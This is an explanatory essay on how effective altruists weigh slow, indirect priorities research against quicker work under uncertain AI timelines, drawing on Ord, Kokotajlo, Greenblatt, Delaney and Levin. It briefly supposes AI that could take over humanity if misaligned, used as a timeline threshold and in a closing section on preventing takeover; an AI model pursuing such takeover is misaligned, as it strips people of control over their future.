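# When to set aside slow, indirect research if transformative AI may arrive soon: how effective altruists decide

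## What slow, indirect research is and why AI timelines put it in question

Effective altruism is a social movement and a field of research. Its members try to work out how a given amount of money or labour can do the most good, and then act on the answer. Many have concluded that they should work on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out, or suffers a collapse or loss of control that permanently destroys its prospects. They usually cite engineered pandemics, nuclear war and artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control as possible causes.

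Priorities research is the study of which problems, interventions or questions deserve resources. It ranges from moral philosophy to comparisons of individual grants. The Global Priorities Institute, an academic centre for this research, operated at the University of Oxford from 2018 to July 2025. Its philosophers, economists and psychologists wrote about the ethics of the long-term future, animal welfare, when to give money away and whether digital minds could matter morally.

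Transformative AI means AI that changes civilisation on a large scale. In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives three examples of a possible threshold: AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chooses this threshold because crossing it would probably seriously disrupt plans that come to fruition afterwards. A person's AI timelines are their probability distribution over the date when AI crosses this threshold or another they specify. Someone who expects that date within a few years has reason to doubt a research project that needs ten years.

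### From a question to a changed outcome

Suppose a philosopher studies whether a charitable foundation should spend more on preventing pandemics or on making AI safe. She has to frame the question, reach a finding and publish it. Someone at the foundation has to read the finding, believe it and move money. The recipients then have to do work they would not otherwise have done, and that work has to prevent harm. The six steps are question, finding, publication, uptake, changed work and changed outcome, and the philosopher controls only the first three.

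Direct work aims to reduce a risk itself, and it takes fewer steps to do so than indirect research. For example, an engineer finds a hole in an AI company's security, the company fixes it, and a thief who would have used it to copy the company's model no longer can.

Each extra step is another chance to fail. Suppose each uncertain step has a 70% chance of success. The philosopher's published finding, with three steps left, then has about a 34% chance of changing an outcome (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), compared with 70% for the engineer's work, which has one step left. The philosopher's research can make up for its worse odds by affecting more people, since a finding that redirects a foundation's budget changes the work of everyone the foundation pays.

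The path was often longer than six steps at the Global Priorities Institute, because part of its mission was to persuade other academics to take up its questions. Besides publishing in journals, the institute circulated working papers, held 20 academic workshops and ran a predoctoral programme in economics whose alumni went on to universities such as Stanford, Chicago and Zurich. Such work develops researchers who may later produce findings, so it is at least one step further from any funder's decision.

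Hard data on how long all this takes are scarce, but Ord estimates about five years for a book, whereas a memo to a funder could go through the same steps in weeks. A book's author has to plan it, win a contract, write it, wait for the publisher, and then wait another year or more for enough readers to absorb it. Ord is thinking partly of *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, which he hesitated to start because he feared that advanced AI might be too close. Many people who now work on the largest risks have told him that it prompted them to do so. His five-year figure is one author's rule of thumb, and it covers roughly the time until readers start their own work.

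Founding a discipline takes longer than writing a book. Ord recalls that when he met the political scientist Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he did not know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and several governments seek their advice. People accept such long delays because a new field can keep growing after its founders have done their part.

### Slow work and indirect work

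Indirectness is the number of steps between the work and its effect, and slowness is the payoff time, the time from starting a project until it changes a decision or an outcome. They tend to go together because every step takes time, but research can be one without the other. A researcher who compares two grants for a funder with a meeting next month is doing indirect work with a payoff time of weeks. A ten-year programme in alignment theory, the study of how in principle to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, is slow but direct in the sense used here, because its subject is the danger itself.

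The distinction between slow and indirect research matters because AI timelines bear on slowness. A six-step chain is as likely to hold if transformative AI arrives in 2040 as in 2070, provided that every step finishes first. Timelines therefore affect the objection that priorities research will come too late, but not the objection that it rarely changes anyone's mind.

The dispute is mainly about work that is both slow and indirect, such as moral philosophy about future generations, early theory about digital minds, and attempts to establish a new academic field. Slow direct work, such as the alignment programme, faces the same deadline, so much of the argument about payoff applies to it too, though its topic grows more pressing as AI advances. Quick work, such as the grant comparison and the security fix, largely avoids this problem. But quick comparisons draw on slow ones. A funder who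 weighs a pandemic grant against an AI grant in an afternoon is relying on somebody's earlier, much longer thinking about how to compare the two.

### What a deadline does to the choice

A comment on Miles Brundage's (2022) essay *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* gives a simple version of the worry. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. The commenter pointed out that a technology that needs 30 years to have its effect is less than half as important to someone whose median date for AGI is 20 years away. That person thinks AGI will more likely than not arrive first, and the calculation assumes the technology has no value if it does.

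Another commenter, who worked on technical AI safety, said their research would depend on how much time was left. With 5 years, they would scale up the most promising existing methods despite their flaws. With 10, they would try for conceptual progress that others could scale up later, and with 20, they would put more effort into clarifying the problems and mentoring newcomers. They added that the proportional difference between timelines matters more than the difference in years, so having 10 years instead of 5 would change their plans a great deal, while having 25 instead of 20 would hardly change them.

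Brundage, who then worked at OpenAI, thought people made too much of timelines. He thought better risk assessment, serious regulation, competent people inside companies and governments, and basic safety and policy research were all worth pursuing as fast as possible on any reasonable forecast. But most of these examples are fairly direct, and he made an exception for extreme differences in timelines, such as one year versus a hundred. That exception matters most for slow, indirect research, and forecasts now span close to that range.

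A finding can also arrive too late in several ways. Humans may no longer be able to act on it, the world may have changed so much that nobody faces the decision it was meant to inform, or AI systems may already have answered the question better. In the last case, the main loss is the effort that went into the research. A simple discount for lateness treats these cases alike, although they call for different responses.

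### How far apart the forecasts are

Forecasters often mean different events when they talk about timelines. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes the time until an AI system has some capability, the time until it has some effect in the physical world, and the time until a "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The last is the firmest deadline for a research project. The best-known forecasts are about capabilities or broad effects, so anyone who uses them has to guess at the gap between those events and the point of no return.

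The earliest dates below come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised the group's forecasts on 10 November 2026. The latest dates come from two surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers that a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting events) gave in April and May 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the other survey, which the research group AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

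| Forecaster | Threshold | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely during 2027, absent a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
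| Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| AI Impacts survey, from Portfolio | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey, from Portfolio | Every occupation is automatable | 50% by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters |

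The experts' date of 2050 is conditional on most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute asked how likely that was, and then in what year it would happen if it did. On that condition, the experts gave a 25% chance of it happening before 2039 and a 75% chance of it happening before 2065. Combined with the 80% chance they gave of it happening before 2100, this means they would give even odds by somewhere in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of two separate questions.

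The wording of a question alone can change a forecast by decades. The AI Impacts survey asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they could fill every occupation. The two thresholds sound nearly equivalent, since machines that met the first could presumably meet the second, but the forecast dates are 56 years apart, and the researchers who ran the survey say they do not know why. Forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus also depend on a disputed definition. Ord reports that the average forecast there of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five over a five-year period. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, criticises the site's definition of AGI as too strict in one way, because it requires robotic skills, which lag behind, and too loose in another, because a system could meet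 it without being able to do most remote jobs. The reviewers also suspect that the site's forecasters are unusually interested in AI.

Even so, definitions don't fully explain the spread, because forecasters also disagree about what will happen. Top-Expert-Dominating AI requires more skill than the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI, yet the AI Futures authors expect it much sooner. The institute's cost limit and its requirement that a majority of panellists agree would add some delay, but hardly decades.

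The earliest forecasts have also changed quickly. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is AI that a company would keep even if that meant laying off all its human software engineers. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the group's timelines were only slightly shorter than before. Then on 5 November, METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimated that AI progress at the company Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. Kokotajlo's model had given a speed-up of that size less than a 4% chance. Eli Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

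Not everyone accepts the evidence behind that shift. Anthropic redacted the most important data in METR's report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), and OpenAI found only a small acceleration when it applied a similar measure to its own models. Ramez Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that AI completes far shorter tasks in real research than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is widening. By contrast, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, though AI experts had underestimated it too. Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under one half and warns against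 plans that work only if AI comes that soon, or only if it does not. Ord goes further and argues for planning across the whole distribution of possible arrival dates.

Someone deciding whether to start a slow, indirect project, or to stay with one, therefore has to work without an agreed date. The decision turns on four questions:

1. Will the research pay off in time? This depends on the payoff time and on the survival chance, the probability that transformative AI has not arrived before then.
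2. How much more, or less, can a given effort achieve if AI comes early? That is a question about leverage. An unlikely early date may deserve more attention than its probability suggests if work done for it counts for more.
3. Could AI systems, or better-informed people, answer the question later? If so, deferring it may be the better use of everyone's time.
4. What does waiting cost? Some decisions may fall due before the better answer arrives, and some may be impossible to reverse.

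## Estimating whether the research will pay off in time

The simplest test of a slow project is its expected value, V × S, where V is what the project would be worth if AI set no deadline and S is its survival chance. V already allows for the ordinary ways research fails, such as a funder ignoring the finding, because those would exist without AI.

The test compares the slow project with an alternative. If the alternative is a quick job that pays off almost at once, the slow project wins when V × S exceeds the quick job's value, so V has to be more than 1/S times that value. With a survival chance of 80%, the slow project has to be 1.25 times as good. With 50% it has to be twice as good, and with 10% ten times. If the alternative also takes a while, the required multiple is the alternative's survival chance divided by the slow project's. For example, if a one-year project has a 95% chance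 of finishing before AI arrives and a six-year project has a 60% chance, the longer one has to be about 1.6 times as good (0.95 ÷ 0.60).

### Why a median date is not a deadline

People often skip this calculation and treat their median date, the date by which they give AI an even chance of having arrived, as a deadline. A reader who commented on Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* had often heard good reasoners talk as though the median were the whole estimate. But a project that produces results close to the median date, whether just before or just after, keeps about half its value.

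Ord reports Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast, as of March 2026, for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The median was 2030. Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that such AI would arrive during the current US presidential term (ending in January 2029), 35% during the next term, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. On these figures, a project finishing in January 2029 keeps 72% of its value, one finishing in January 2033 keeps 37%, and one finishing in January 2037 keeps 24%. Someone who took 2030 as a deadline would wrongly count the first at full value and the other two at nothing.

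The most likely single year is an even worse guide. Kokotajlo's distribution peaked in 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance of AI reaching his threshold by then. He also gave a 10% chance that it would take more than about 25 years. Ord thinks that summarizing this distribution as "4 years" misleads almost everyone, because listeners take it to mean three to five years.

### The argument for a broad distribution

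Ord argues that because experts persistently disagree, people should replace both short and long timelines with a broad distribution that puts real probability on dates from a few years to many decades away. Both camps have moved their dates much earlier as evidence came in and still disagree, so he doesn't think the disagreement is simply stubbornness. When two equally well-informed people disagree, each is the one who sees less clearly about half the time, so a forecaster with a narrow range has to assume that a great many peers are wrong. Those peers also know different things. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in August 2026, Ord gives the example of economists, who have studied many waves of automation and may understand the replacement of human labour better than AI specialists do.

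He adds that most forecasters who publish full distributions already have broad ones. The research group Epoch AI summarised leading estimates in 2023, and each had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide. In Katja Grace's survey of more than 2,000 machine-learning researchers, the interval ran from about four years to more than a hundred.

Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, was nervous about relying on those intervals. He pointed out that the AI Futures Project has spent much more time modelling rapid progress than slow progress, so its later dates may reflect little more than a sense that things could take longer. That is a fair objection to using the published tails as evidence, but it doesn't affect the argument from disagreement. That argument, however, depends on treating other forecasters as peers, and a forecaster with good grounds for trusting their own model over other people's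 can reasonably adjust their forecast less than Ord would like.

A broad distribution also doesn't justify planning around whichever date is most convenient. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year but carries on as usual because the experts also find it credible that it won't. A researcher who is fond of a ten-year project is similarly tempted to assume that transformative AI will arrive late enough for the project to pay off.

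A broad distribution over arrival dates also doesn't determine the chance that a project will finish before transformative AI arrives. For a five-year project, that chance depends only on how much probability the distribution puts in the next five years. Ord's and Kokotajlo's distributions are both broad, but they put very different amounts there.

### Ord's book under two forecasts

Ord gives the example of a book, which he expects to take about five years to have its effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. To be worth choosing, it therefore needs to be only 1.25 times as good as an immediate alternative. Few authors could estimate a book's value to within 25%, so with these numbers AI timelines would seldom change the decision to write one.

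For a while after *The Precipice* came out, Ord thought the chance of AI arriving soon left no time to write another book. He now says he was mistaken about the strength of that argument. AI might still arrive before another book had its effect, but a modest chance of this only modestly reduces the book's expected value.

Kokotajlo's March forecast gives a different result. Five years from then is the spring of 2031, which falls between the 2030 median, when half the value is left, and January 2033, when 37% is left. It is closer to the median, so a fair estimate is that about 46% of the value would be left. The book would then have to be about 2.2 times as good as the immediate alternative.

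The two results differ partly because they use different thresholds. Kokotajlo's forecast is about what AI can do. Ord chose his threshold to mark the deadline for having an impact, and it also requires AI to be already speeding up science and technology, so the world could reach it well after Kokotajlo's. Ord guesses in the interview that a superintelligent system (one far beyond human intelligence) might still need between six months and 20 years, depending on the job, to perform at a senior level, because some experience takes calendar time to gain. Someone who accepts Kokotajlo's dates but thinks human decisions will still count for two years after his threshold should use the three-year survival chance, roughly 70%, for a five-year book.

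Even the milestones in Ord's definition could be reached years apart. One commenter on Ord's essay found it plausible that AI capable of taking over would come years after AI that had made half of all people unemployable, and said that a principled forecast would need a separate distribution for each. Another replied that AI able to replace half of all workers would probably also be doing AI research very fast, so AI capable of taking over would soon follow. A planner doesn't have to settle this, but does have to ask which event would make a particular project worthless. The deadline may be mass unemployment for a study of how to retrain displaced workers, while for a theory of alignment it is the moment when a misaligned system could take over.

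Kokotajlo's dates have also moved since March. In the interview, recorded in July, Ord said Kokotajlo's median was still about four years away, but his 90th percentile had moved from after 2050 to 2040. This change hardly affects a five-year book, because its chance of paying off in time depends on the forecast up to and just past the median. It matters much more for a 14-year attempt to found a discipline, which would keep only 10% of its value and so would have to be ten times as good as the alternative.

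People who cannot choose between forecasts can mix them, as Ord suggests doing with several experts' distributions. This means averaging the survival chances. If we ignore the forecasts' different thresholds, 80% and 46% average to 63%, which gives a hurdle of about 1.6. Averaging the two hurdles instead would give about 1.7, which is slightly too strict.

### What a slowdown would change

If governments or companies slowed AI enough to push every date in a forecast back by two years, the chance that AI arrives within five years would fall to the old chance that it arrives within three. Ord's 80% interval begins at three years, so he gives a 10% chance of arrival by then, and his book's survival chance would rise to about 90%. Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance of arrival by January 2029, a little under three years after Ord's essay, so his forecast would raise the book's survival chance to roughly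 70%.

| Forecast | Value the book keeps | How many times as good as an immediate alternative it must be | Value kept after a two-year delay | How many times as good it must then be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 80% | 1.25 | about 90% | 1.1 |
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | about 46% | 2.2 | about 70% | 1.4 |

Apart from Ord's 80%, these numbers are rough readings of the published figures, and neither man has made the shifted forecasts. The delay helps slow research more under Kokotajlo's forecast because that forecast put more probability on AI arriving in the fourth and fifth years, so the delay moves more of it later. A slowdown would therefore strengthen the case for slow research most among people who expect AI soon.

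A possible slowdown should be weighted by its probability. If a slowdown has a 20% chance of happening and would raise the book's survival chance on Kokotajlo's forecast from 46% to 70%, the overall survival chance is about 51% (0.8 × 46% + 0.2 × 70%), which still leaves a hurdle of nearly two.

It also matters whether the forecast already includes a slowdown. Ord complains to 80,000 Hours that many forecasters estimate when companies could build transformative AI if nothing got in their way, whereas most planners need to know when it will exist. He thinks there is at least a 10% chance that deliberate choices, such as a global moratorium, will keep it from arriving by 2040. Moving a forecast later to allow for such delays corrects an omission if the forecast estimates when AI could be built, but risks counting the same delay twice if, like Ord's, it estimates when AI will exist.

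Slow research might even help cause a delay. Ord's example is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose team is exploring fundamentally different approaches to alignment that might offer better guarantees. Governments may be more willing to sign a future treaty delaying superintelligence if the team can show them a credible way to get the technology's benefits safely later. Multiplying V by S misses this effect because it assumes the project can't influence the arrival date.

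### Partial results, leftover value and overruns

Many projects deliver value in stages, but the calculations so far assume that it all arrives on one day and is lost if AI comes first. To account for stages, we can multiply the value expected at each date by the chance that AI has not arrived by then, and add the results. On Kokotajlo's March figures, a research programme that delivers a third of its value in each of January 2029, January 2033 and January 2037 keeps about 44% of its value, the average of 72%, 37% and 24%. If everything arrived in 2037, it would keep only 24%. A researcher who expects AI soon can therefore preserve more of a project's expected value by publishing in parts, provided that each part is useful by itself.

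Projects that depend on growth tend to produce most of their results late. In 2009, Ord and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to donate part of their income. Five years after Ord had the idea, dozens of people were working on it together. After 17 years, more than 10,000 had joined. Most of the growth came in the later years, which a similar project starting now would not have if transformative AI arrived early.

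Some of a project's value may outlast the arrival of transformative AI. Ord says that plans which come to fruition afterwards are likely to suffer significant disruption, but he doesn't say they will be worthless. If a fraction r of the value remains, the project's expected value is V × (S + r(1 − S)). If r is 25%, the book keeps 85% of its value on Ord's forecast, instead of 80%. On Kokotajlo's March forecast it keeps about 60% instead of 46%, and the hurdle falls from 2.2 to 1.7. People with early forecasts therefore have more reason to estimate r carefully. It will be close to zero for a finding that AI systems have already improved on, and higher for one that people can still use.

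Delays reduce the expected value of slow projects. If the book took seven years instead of five, it would be finished in the spring of 2033. Under Kokotajlo's March forecast, it would then keep just under 37% of its value, so it would have to be about 2.7 times as good as the alternative. Ord does not give a figure for seven years, but a straight line from 80% at five years to 50% at his 2038 median suggests about 70%, so the book would have to be about 1.4 times as good. Any time that readers need to turn the book's ideas into work of their own counts as further delay. An author who isn't sure how long a project will take should average the survival chance over the possible finishing dates.

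On the other hand, an author who sees AI progress leap ahead in the second year can abandon the manuscript and lose two years of work instead of five. This only helps if the warning comes in time, and Ord expects the uncertainty to last until transformative AI is upon us. Still, other things being equal, the decision looks better each year that AI does not arrive. An author who has worked for three and a half years needs only another year and a half before it does.

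### How often slow projects pass the test

Besides books and foundational research, Ord lists other work that can be very valuable, but only after some years. People can found a research field, an organisation or a movement. They can also complete a PhD, make a major career change, advance within a government or large organisation, or train promising students in AI safety or governance. He says shorter-term options would be better than most of these if only the next three years counted.

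He guesses that when someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after they take AI timelines into account. He reasons that the best option is quite often several times better than the second best, which is enough to make up for the value it loses by coming late. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Wiblin makes the same point with larger numbers. A five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value, but having 10 or 100 times the impact would easily make up for that.

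On Ord's forecast, the hurdle for projects of this length rises from 1.25 at five years to about 1.7 at ten, using the same straight line as before. On Kokotajlo's March forecast, it rises from 2.2 to about 3.7. If half of slow projects clear the hurdle on Ord's forecast, fewer would clear it on Kokotajlo's.

Ord offers no data on how far people's best and second-best options differ, and his examples are all successes. Giving What We Can grew, AI governance became a field, and *The Precipice* found readers. Someone planning a new movement has to average over all such attempts, including the many that never get going. A project that would do ten times as much good as the alternative, but has a one in ten chance of working and otherwise achieves nothing, is no better in expectation than the alternative, even before considering AI. The planner should therefore discount large multipliers for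 the chance of failure before including them in V.

Ord suspects that many people reject slow projects because they can imagine the regret. He pictures transformative AI arriving three and a half years into his work on a new book, when the manuscript is written and the publisher is typesetting it. He would feel awful, but despite the bad outcome, his decision to write the book might still have been right when he made it. He knows of no textbook on rationality that lists the risk of feeling foolish as a criterion for making decisions.

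### Considerations outside the calculation

Research can go out of date before transformative AI arrives. Ord points out that if it comes in 2035, the United States will have had at least one change of president, other companies may lead the industry, and the core technology may be different. A study tailored to today's politics or AI companies could lose its value years before then. Abstract work, such as moral philosophy about future generations, is less likely to go out of date, which is an advantage over many quicker projects.

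The calculation also leaves out whether AI systems could do the research later and which decisions would go wrong in the meantime. It values the immediate alternative the same whenever AI arrives, which Ord accepts is wrong for some direct work. AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, so an extra person can achieve more now, and he thinks that in some cases this matters more than the chance of slow work coming too late. After Wiblin read him a reply by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argues that most people should focus on early arrival, Ord told 80,000 Hours that he had perhaps focused too much on the discount for lateness. If neglect doubled the value of the immediate alternative, the hurdle for his book would also double, from 1.25 to 2.5.

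## Deciding how much weight early arrival deserves

The survival chance does not include leverage, which is how much a given effort improves the outcome if AI arrives at a given time. A scenario deserves weight in someone's plans equal to its probability multiplied by its leverage.

Suppose a researcher gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within three years and an 80% chance of arriving later. If a year of her work would do four times as much good in the early case, the two cases deserve equal weight (20 × 4 = 80 × 1). If disaster were certain by some date whatever anyone did, her work would achieve nothing in that scenario, so she should give it no weight, however likely it is, and plan for the others.

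Daniel Kokotajlo raised the issue in November 2020, in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?* He and his colleagues had come to expect AI sooner and were rethinking their priorities. He suspected that AI safety would be more neglected if AI came soon, which would be a reason to act as if it will, but he was very unsure how the considerations balanced and asked his readers. People have since added more considerations without settling the question. In *What timelines to act on*, the researcher Oscar Delaney collects reasons on both sides and says it is hard to know how they balance. He also points out that people have paid far more attention to how likely each arrival date is than to how much they could influence the outcome if AI arrived then.

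Even Ord recommends giving early arrival somewhat more weight than its raw probability, because the world would be least prepared for AI then. People disagree about how much more weight it should get, and in whose decisions.

### Reasons for extra weight, and replies to them

Ryan Greenblatt's first reason for giving early arrival more weight, in his comment on Ord's essay, is that fewer people will have worked on the problem. If AI arrives in 2028, roughly the same people who are working on it today will have prepared for it. If it arrives in 2040, governments, companies and a much bigger research field will have had years to work on it, so one person's contribution will be a smaller share. Delaney adds that the world does not yet take a near-term intelligence explosion (a rapid rise in AI capabilities once AI does the research) very seriously, which gives unusual influence to the few who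 do.

The size of this effect depends on how fast the field grows. William MacAskill and Mia Taylor put the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10–25% a year in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). The newsletter version, *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, cites estimates by Benjamin Todd, who found that the number of people grew by 10–20% a year from 2015 to 2020. The money they had committed grew by about 24% a year, excluding funds from the collapsed crypto exchange FTX. A field that grows by 10–25% a year becomes two to six times as large in eight years. If an extra person's usefulness falls in proportion to the number already at work, the same person would achieve between a half and a sixth as much in 2035 as in 2027.

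But Delaney points out that many people in the field are young and at the stage when careers advance fastest, so they will have more influence if AI comes later. A student who could do little before 2028 might run a research team by 2035. If her contribution grows as fast as the field, her share of the total stays the same, and neglect gives her no reason to favour early dates. The argument from neglect is much stronger for someone already near the peak of their influence.

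How neglected an arrival date is also depends on what everyone else is preparing for. Ord thinks people who work on the AI transition already hedge strongly against early arrival, and that some may have gone further and started betting on it, though he admits that the full range of their work is hard to see. A commenter disagreed, having seen almost no research on how to solve problems other than alignment if AI came soon. Both could be right, since safety work inside AI companies may lean towards early arrival and research on other problems towards late arrival. Delaney suggests analysing how the safety community divides its effort between possible dates. Without that analysis, nobody can say with much confidence which dates get less effort than their probability warrants.

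The second reason is that the near future is easier to predict. Someone who prepares for 2028 knows roughly which companies will matter, how they will build their systems and who will hold political power. One answer to Kokotajlo's question argued that people who cared about safety would have more influence if AI came soon, because they would know which projects were going to build it and some already worked there. If it came later, a less sympathetic company or a national government might build it instead.

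Ord describes how much could change by 2035. China might have built its own chip industry in response to American export controls, or invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its largest source of chips. Unemployment might have reached double digits, and people who had warned about AI for years might have lost credibility because their warnings hadn't yet come true. These possibilities make it hard to design a policy for 2035 today.

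Some of these changes would also create opportunities. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord says that mass unemployment could make slowing AI popular with voters, and that the longer AI takes, the more likely it is that national or international projects will replace companies at the frontier. Delaney mentions a nearer opportunity, saying that people who think the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to arguments for AI safety rules may do better to prepare for a later date. A safety engineer at a leading company therefore gains more from predictability than a campaigner for a treaty does, because the campaigner may need the political situation to change.

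Greenblatt's third reason is that early arrival is riskier, and he thinks most kinds of work achieve more where the risk is higher. Delaney makes a similar argument for optimists, who think disaster is unlikely overall. Much of the risk they see probably lies in worlds where AI comes unusually soon, so if they mainly want to prevent disaster, they should concentrate on those worlds. He also gives an opposing argument for pessimists, which he calls "playing to your outs". A card player who can win only if a particular card turns up should play as if it will. Similarly, if people expect disaster in most worlds, humanity may survive mainly in those where AI comes late, so they should work on making the most of those worlds.

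These two arguments are compatible, because effort usually matters most when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a year of work improves the odds of success by 1%, regardless of when AI arrives. The chance of success then rises by about 1% × p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of disaster. An optimist might put the chance of disaster at 20% if AI comes early and 2% if it comes late. A year of work would then remove about 0.16 percentage points of risk in the early case and 0.02 in the late case, so work has eight times the leverage if AI comes early. A pessimist might put the chance of disaster at 98% early and 80% late, in which case work has eight times the leverage if AI comes late. The optimist and the pessimist therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same assumption about work, and Greenblatt acknowledges that this part of his case is sensitive to his views on risk.

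Fourth, plans for early arrival are easier to change. If AI arrives later than expected, people have time to make a new plan, whereas someone who prepared for 2045 and meets transformative AI in 2028 has no time to do so. Greenblatt also expects work aimed at early arrival to remain fairly useful if AI comes late, and work aimed at late arrival to be less useful if AI comes early. MacAskill and Taylor partly agree, because work aimed at early arrival builds a research community that can later turn to other problems.

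The main exception is work whose stages must happen in order, such as Delaney's example of community building, which nobody can rush at the end. Someone who spends each year preparing only for the next three will keep postponing a ten-year project. If transformative AI arrives in 2040, they will have had time for the project but never started it. The freedom to change plans later is a good reason to postpone a task only if the task can be done quickly.

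Greenblatt also gives a psychological reason. He expects people to think more concretely, and with fewer biases, about events that are close. That seems plausible, but he gives no evidence of how large this effect is.

Delaney finds the reasons for focusing on early arrival a bit stronger. He suggests that people should perhaps focus on the 30th percentile of their timelines, the date by which they think there is a 30% chance that transformative AI will have arrived. On Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast, that date is early 2029, about a year before his median. On Ord's, it is about 2033, by the same straight-line estimate as before. A book that takes five years to write, started in March 2026, would be finished in 2031, after the first date but about two years before the second.

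Delaney admits that a single percentile is a shortcut. He also thinks people with the same forecast should often prepare for different dates. He would have staff at leading AI companies and in key government jobs focus on very early dates, and high-school students on later ones.

### How leverage can reverse a decision

In *Timelines to what?*, Levin (2026) gives a numerical example of a person choosing between a two-year master's degree in public policy, from January 2027 to December 2028, and going straight into an entry-level policy job. He assumes that the degree would make them 40% more effective per year afterwards, until the end of 2036, when the rest of their record will matter more. He also assumes that their effectiveness is otherwise constant.

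If they treat the end of 2033 as a deadline, the two options are exactly equal, because five years of work at 1.4 times the effectiveness with the degree amounts to the same as seven years without it. When Levin replaces the deadline with a spread of possible dates, getting the degree comes out slightly ahead.

He then argues that when AI reaches some capability matters less than when people make the most important decisions about it. People have probably made some of those decisions already. They will make others shortly before or after AI becomes dangerous, and if humanity survives that period, people will still have to decide how to use what AI can do. The important decisions are therefore spread over many years, and many of them may come after AI has passed the usual milestones.

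Levin reads Greenblatt as giving roughly a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. But when the two discussed how the importance of decisions is spread over time, Greenblatt endorsed something like 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after 2036. So he places most of the importance after his median date for automated AI research.

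We can score the degree on these figures, leaving out the years after 2036, when the degree makes no difference. Someone who skips it works through all of the first three periods and scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. Someone who takes it misses the first period but is 1.4 times as effective in the other two, and so scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63, which now puts taking the degree 5% ahead.

Finally, Levin accounts for leverage. He counts work before 2029 three times as heavily as work in 2029–2036, and work after 2036 a third as heavily, for reasons he takes from Greenblatt, mainly neglect and predictability. He then multiplies importance by leverage and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

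| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage | Importance × leverage | Share after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13 | 13% |

Skipping the degree becomes the better choice, now scoring about 87 against about 61 for taking it, because the degree would keep the graduate away during the two years that count most.

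Levin warns that the multipliers may be totally wrong. He got them by "crudely repurposing" the median answers from a 2024 internal survey at his employer, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, which had asked a slightly different question. He thinks the arguments for a larger difference between early and late work are about as good as those for a smaller one.

His verdict on the degree can hold even if his estimates are far off. With leverage of 1 in 2029–2036, skipping the degree is better whenever leverage before 2029 is above 1.2. If it is 3, the degree would have to double the person's effectiveness to be worth taking. The multiplier of a third for the years after 2036 doesn't affect this choice, since the degree makes no difference by then. But that multiplier may matter more than anything else in the table for a slow research project, because such a project would do much of its good in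 those years.

Levin says he probably won't return to his own degree after his current four-year leave of absence, but he doesn't conclude that nobody should take a master's degree. He also isn't sure that the AI safety field as a whole is far from the split his numbers suggest.

### What preventing a takeover is worth

Greenblatt's comment and Levin's calculation both leave out how much a reduction in risk is worth. MacAskill and Taylor argue that this also depends on when AI arrives. Preventing an AI takeover does more good if the people who remain in control build a good future than if a dictator is in control.

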